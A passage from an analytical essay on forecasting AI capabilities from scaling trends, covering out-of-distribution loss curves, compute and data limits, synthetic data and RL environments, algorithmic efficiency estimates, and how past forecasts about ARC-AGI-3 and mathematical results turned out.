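They then fit an S-shaped curve relating a model's loss on this text to its average score on a group of benchmarks. The curve held across models with different designs and training data, but a curve based on in-distribution loss did not. When they switched the training data partway through a run, the relationship between in-distribution loss and scores changed abruptly, while the relationship between loss on this text and scores stayed consistent.

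This improvement helps developers compare training mixes, but it does little to forecast performance on unfamiliar problems. The mean squared error of 0.0015 means that predictions typically miss by about 4 points, more than the entire 2.5% error in the example. The curve also assumes that a low enough loss leads to a perfect score, which rules out irreducible error. The "reasoning" group consists of HellaSwag and PIQA, two old multiple-choice tests about everyday situations. Sun and colleagues checked whether the new loss follows a scaling law using only models with 10 to 324 million active parameters.

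Their text is also out-of-distribution (OOD) only in a weak sense, because the passages come from FineWeb, a public collection that developers use for pretraining. The method starts from existing benchmark questions, so nobody could use it for a kind of problem that doesn't exist yet.

A more efficient way of testing could at least make the slopes more precise. According to Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026), researchers matched the accuracy of the usual method with as few as 50 questions, instead of 10,000 or more, by choosing harder questions when a model answers correctly. Researchers could use the resources saved to test more models on new problems, though they would still have to write the problems.

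### How much compute developers can get

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take 5.7 years and a 100-million-fold increase would take 11.4 years. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest training run of known size. The same increases over Grok 4 would require about 5 × 10³⁰ and 5 × 10³⁴ operations.

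The table shows how large a single training run could be in 2030, according to Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several sites in the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays during training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

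The last constraint exists because each adjustment of the parameters has to wait for the one before it, and each takes longer in a larger model. By the study's estimate, about 2 × 10²⁹ operations are feasible under all the constraints, with power likely to run short first. That is 400 times the compute of Grok 4. In the example, it would reduce the 40% error to about 7% with the steeper slope and 16% with the shallower one. A run of 5 × 10³⁰ operations would need more power than the supply forecast in the study, and one of 5 × 10³⁴ would be 250 times as large as the highest figure in the table.

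Growth in training compute may also slow before 2030. Longer training runs have accounted for about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer would usually do better to wait for newer chips and methods.

Frontier labs' rising share of the world's AI compute is another temporary source of growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the total at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the total only until they use most of it. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. To keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, starting from around $1 trillion. The article concludes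 that this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

The capacity of newly sold AI chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, the 10,000-fold increase would take 10 years and the 100-million-fold increase would take 20.

### Text, synthetic data and RL environments

Under the Chinchilla recipe, developers increase parameters and tokens by the same factor, so 10,000 times the compute calls for 100 times the tokens. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-made material, so a 10,000-fold increase in compute would call for 3,000 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text exist, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The central estimate is ten times what MAI-Thinking-1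 used, which would be enough for about a hundredfold increase in compute.

Training text may run out sooner, because mixture-of-experts models need more tokens for each active parameter. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the best ratio of tokens to active parameters is about three times that of an ordinary model when one in eight experts is active, and six times when one in 32 is. Images and video could increase the supply of data tenfold or more, but it isn't clear how much they would help with reasoning.

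Synthetic data can supply the needed quantity. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* notes that OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. A year of output at that rate exceeds MAI-Thinking-1's whole pretraining set. RL generates even more text per token of human data. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, was trained on tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers, and generated trillions of tokens in its attempts to solve them.

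It is less clear whether this adds anything unfamiliar. *AI in 2030* warns that a language model can generate only what its learned distribution contains, and important abilities may lie outside it. Checking answers partly overcomes this limit because it adds information the model didn't have about which attempts are right. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a program identifies the correct one, training on it makes the rare solution common.

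But this adds new solutions more readily than new kinds of problem. New kinds of problem come mainly from the people who design RL environments, in which a model acts and a program grades the result. A developer can generate a million mazes from one environment, but the last 900,000 may teach the model very little. In the experiments with known data, adding more varied examples helped in cases where adding similar ones did not. A forecast based on compute alone leaves out the number of different environments, which may matter more than compute for unfamiliar problems.

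Developers can buy varied environments or, more cheaply, have models write them. But variety is then limited again, because a model will tend to invent environments like those it has seen. Some transfer does occur, as from the training games in *Witness* to unrelated tests. If such transfer grows with the number of environments, developers may not need to anticipate every kind of problem.

### Better algorithms

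Developers also learn to get the same results with less compute. Forecasters usually account for this by multiplying the two:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. The table applies this estimate to the example, assuming training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

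| Yearly efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute | Years to 10,000 times | Years to 100 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times a year | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 2 times | 10 times a year | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 10 times | 50 times a year | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 50 times | 250 times a year | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Ho's best guess is that even the harder target is less than five years away. Other estimates of algorithmic progress are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. This rate may not apply to a company trying to solve problems that no model can solve, because a company that is catching up can train on the outputs of a stronger model.

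It is also doubtful that forecasters can simply multiply efficiency by compute. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed newer techniques from a small transformer one at a time and found that together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network. The advantage of transformers grows with scale, and Ho reports that it was about sixfold at 10¹⁵ operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. To explain the historical gains, Gundlach and colleagues had to extend such trends to 10²³ operations, far beyond their experiments, so their exact figures are uncertain.

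*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of how this misleads forecasters. Suppose transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. If developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only built larger models, the usual method would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms by 2025, even though the algorithms had stayed the same. A forecaster who multiplied this gain by the growth in compute would count an effect of scale as a separate source of progress, and would expect it to continue even if compute stopped growing.

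Better data may also account for much of the measured progress, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. For example, a small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay on algorithmic progress suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the hardware and 8 from better data. The better data consists of selected educational texts, which would be expected to help on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The factor of 8 might be much smaller on a game without instructions. Forecasts for unfamiliar problems therefore can't simply assume the efficiency gains measured on familiar tests.

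Forecasts based on training compute can also be too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists analyses of two developments that a curve fitted to earlier models would have missed. One found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Another found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks.

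### How past forecasts turned out

In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what models can do. That claim remains untested, even though the mathematical results of 2026 showed more than modest progress in the year after the interview. At five times a year, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years, and developers changed their training methods at the same time. The results would count against his claim only if more scale with the same methods had produced them.

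ARC Prize was more clearly wrong to expect that models would need many more actions than people even in the ARC-AGI-3 games they could complete. Programs that try moves by brute force still do, but GPT-6 Astra, which works out the rules first, does not. A system can therefore learn quickly within a game even if it needed an enormous amount of training beforehand. OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's training, so it is unclear whether scale was the reason.

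In July 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge observed that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year if the line on its chart were extended. By December the best score was 100% with a provider's own harness and 81.2% with the standard one, so the forecast was right or nearly right, depending on the harness. But the forecast depended on whether growth was assumed to be exponential or linear. OpenAI's score had risen from 0.43% to 7.8% in about three months. Another rise by the same factor would have taken it past 100% by October, while adding the same number of points each quarter would have given only about 22% by the end of the year. The chart also plotted scores against time rather than compute, so the trend included the effects of new training methods, practice on similar games and everything else that changed.

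*AI in 2030* was more cautious. In September 2025, it gave the ability to "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem" as an example of something that had improved little with scaling, and it treated such tasks as unpredictable. OpenAI's release of hundreds of mathematical results just over a year later justified this caution. A task that every model fails can become solvable well before there is a trend to extrapolate. A lack of past improvement is therefore poor evidence that scaling has reached a limit, though it is equally poor evidence that more scaling will be enough.

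Pachocki's forecast that further abilities will appear at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70 is still unresolved. The compute needed to get there from 0.76 depends on the irreducible loss, which is unknown. In Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the Chinchilla curve, reducible loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.18 when developers divide the compute well between parameters and tokens. If loss on OpenAI's code followed the same slope, reaching 0.69 would take about 25 times the compute with an irreducible loss of 0.6, but only 2.5 times with one of 0.3. If compute grew fivefold each year, that would take about two years in the first case and seven months in the second. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki also suggests that AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, which would allow models to reach that level sooner without extra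 compute.

When a model reaches that loss, it will be hard to tell whether he was right, because he doesn't name the abilities and some new ability will almost certainly have appeared by then. OpenAI could make the forecast testable by publishing, before the model finishes training, which unfamiliar problems it expects the model to solve and which it expects the model to fail.
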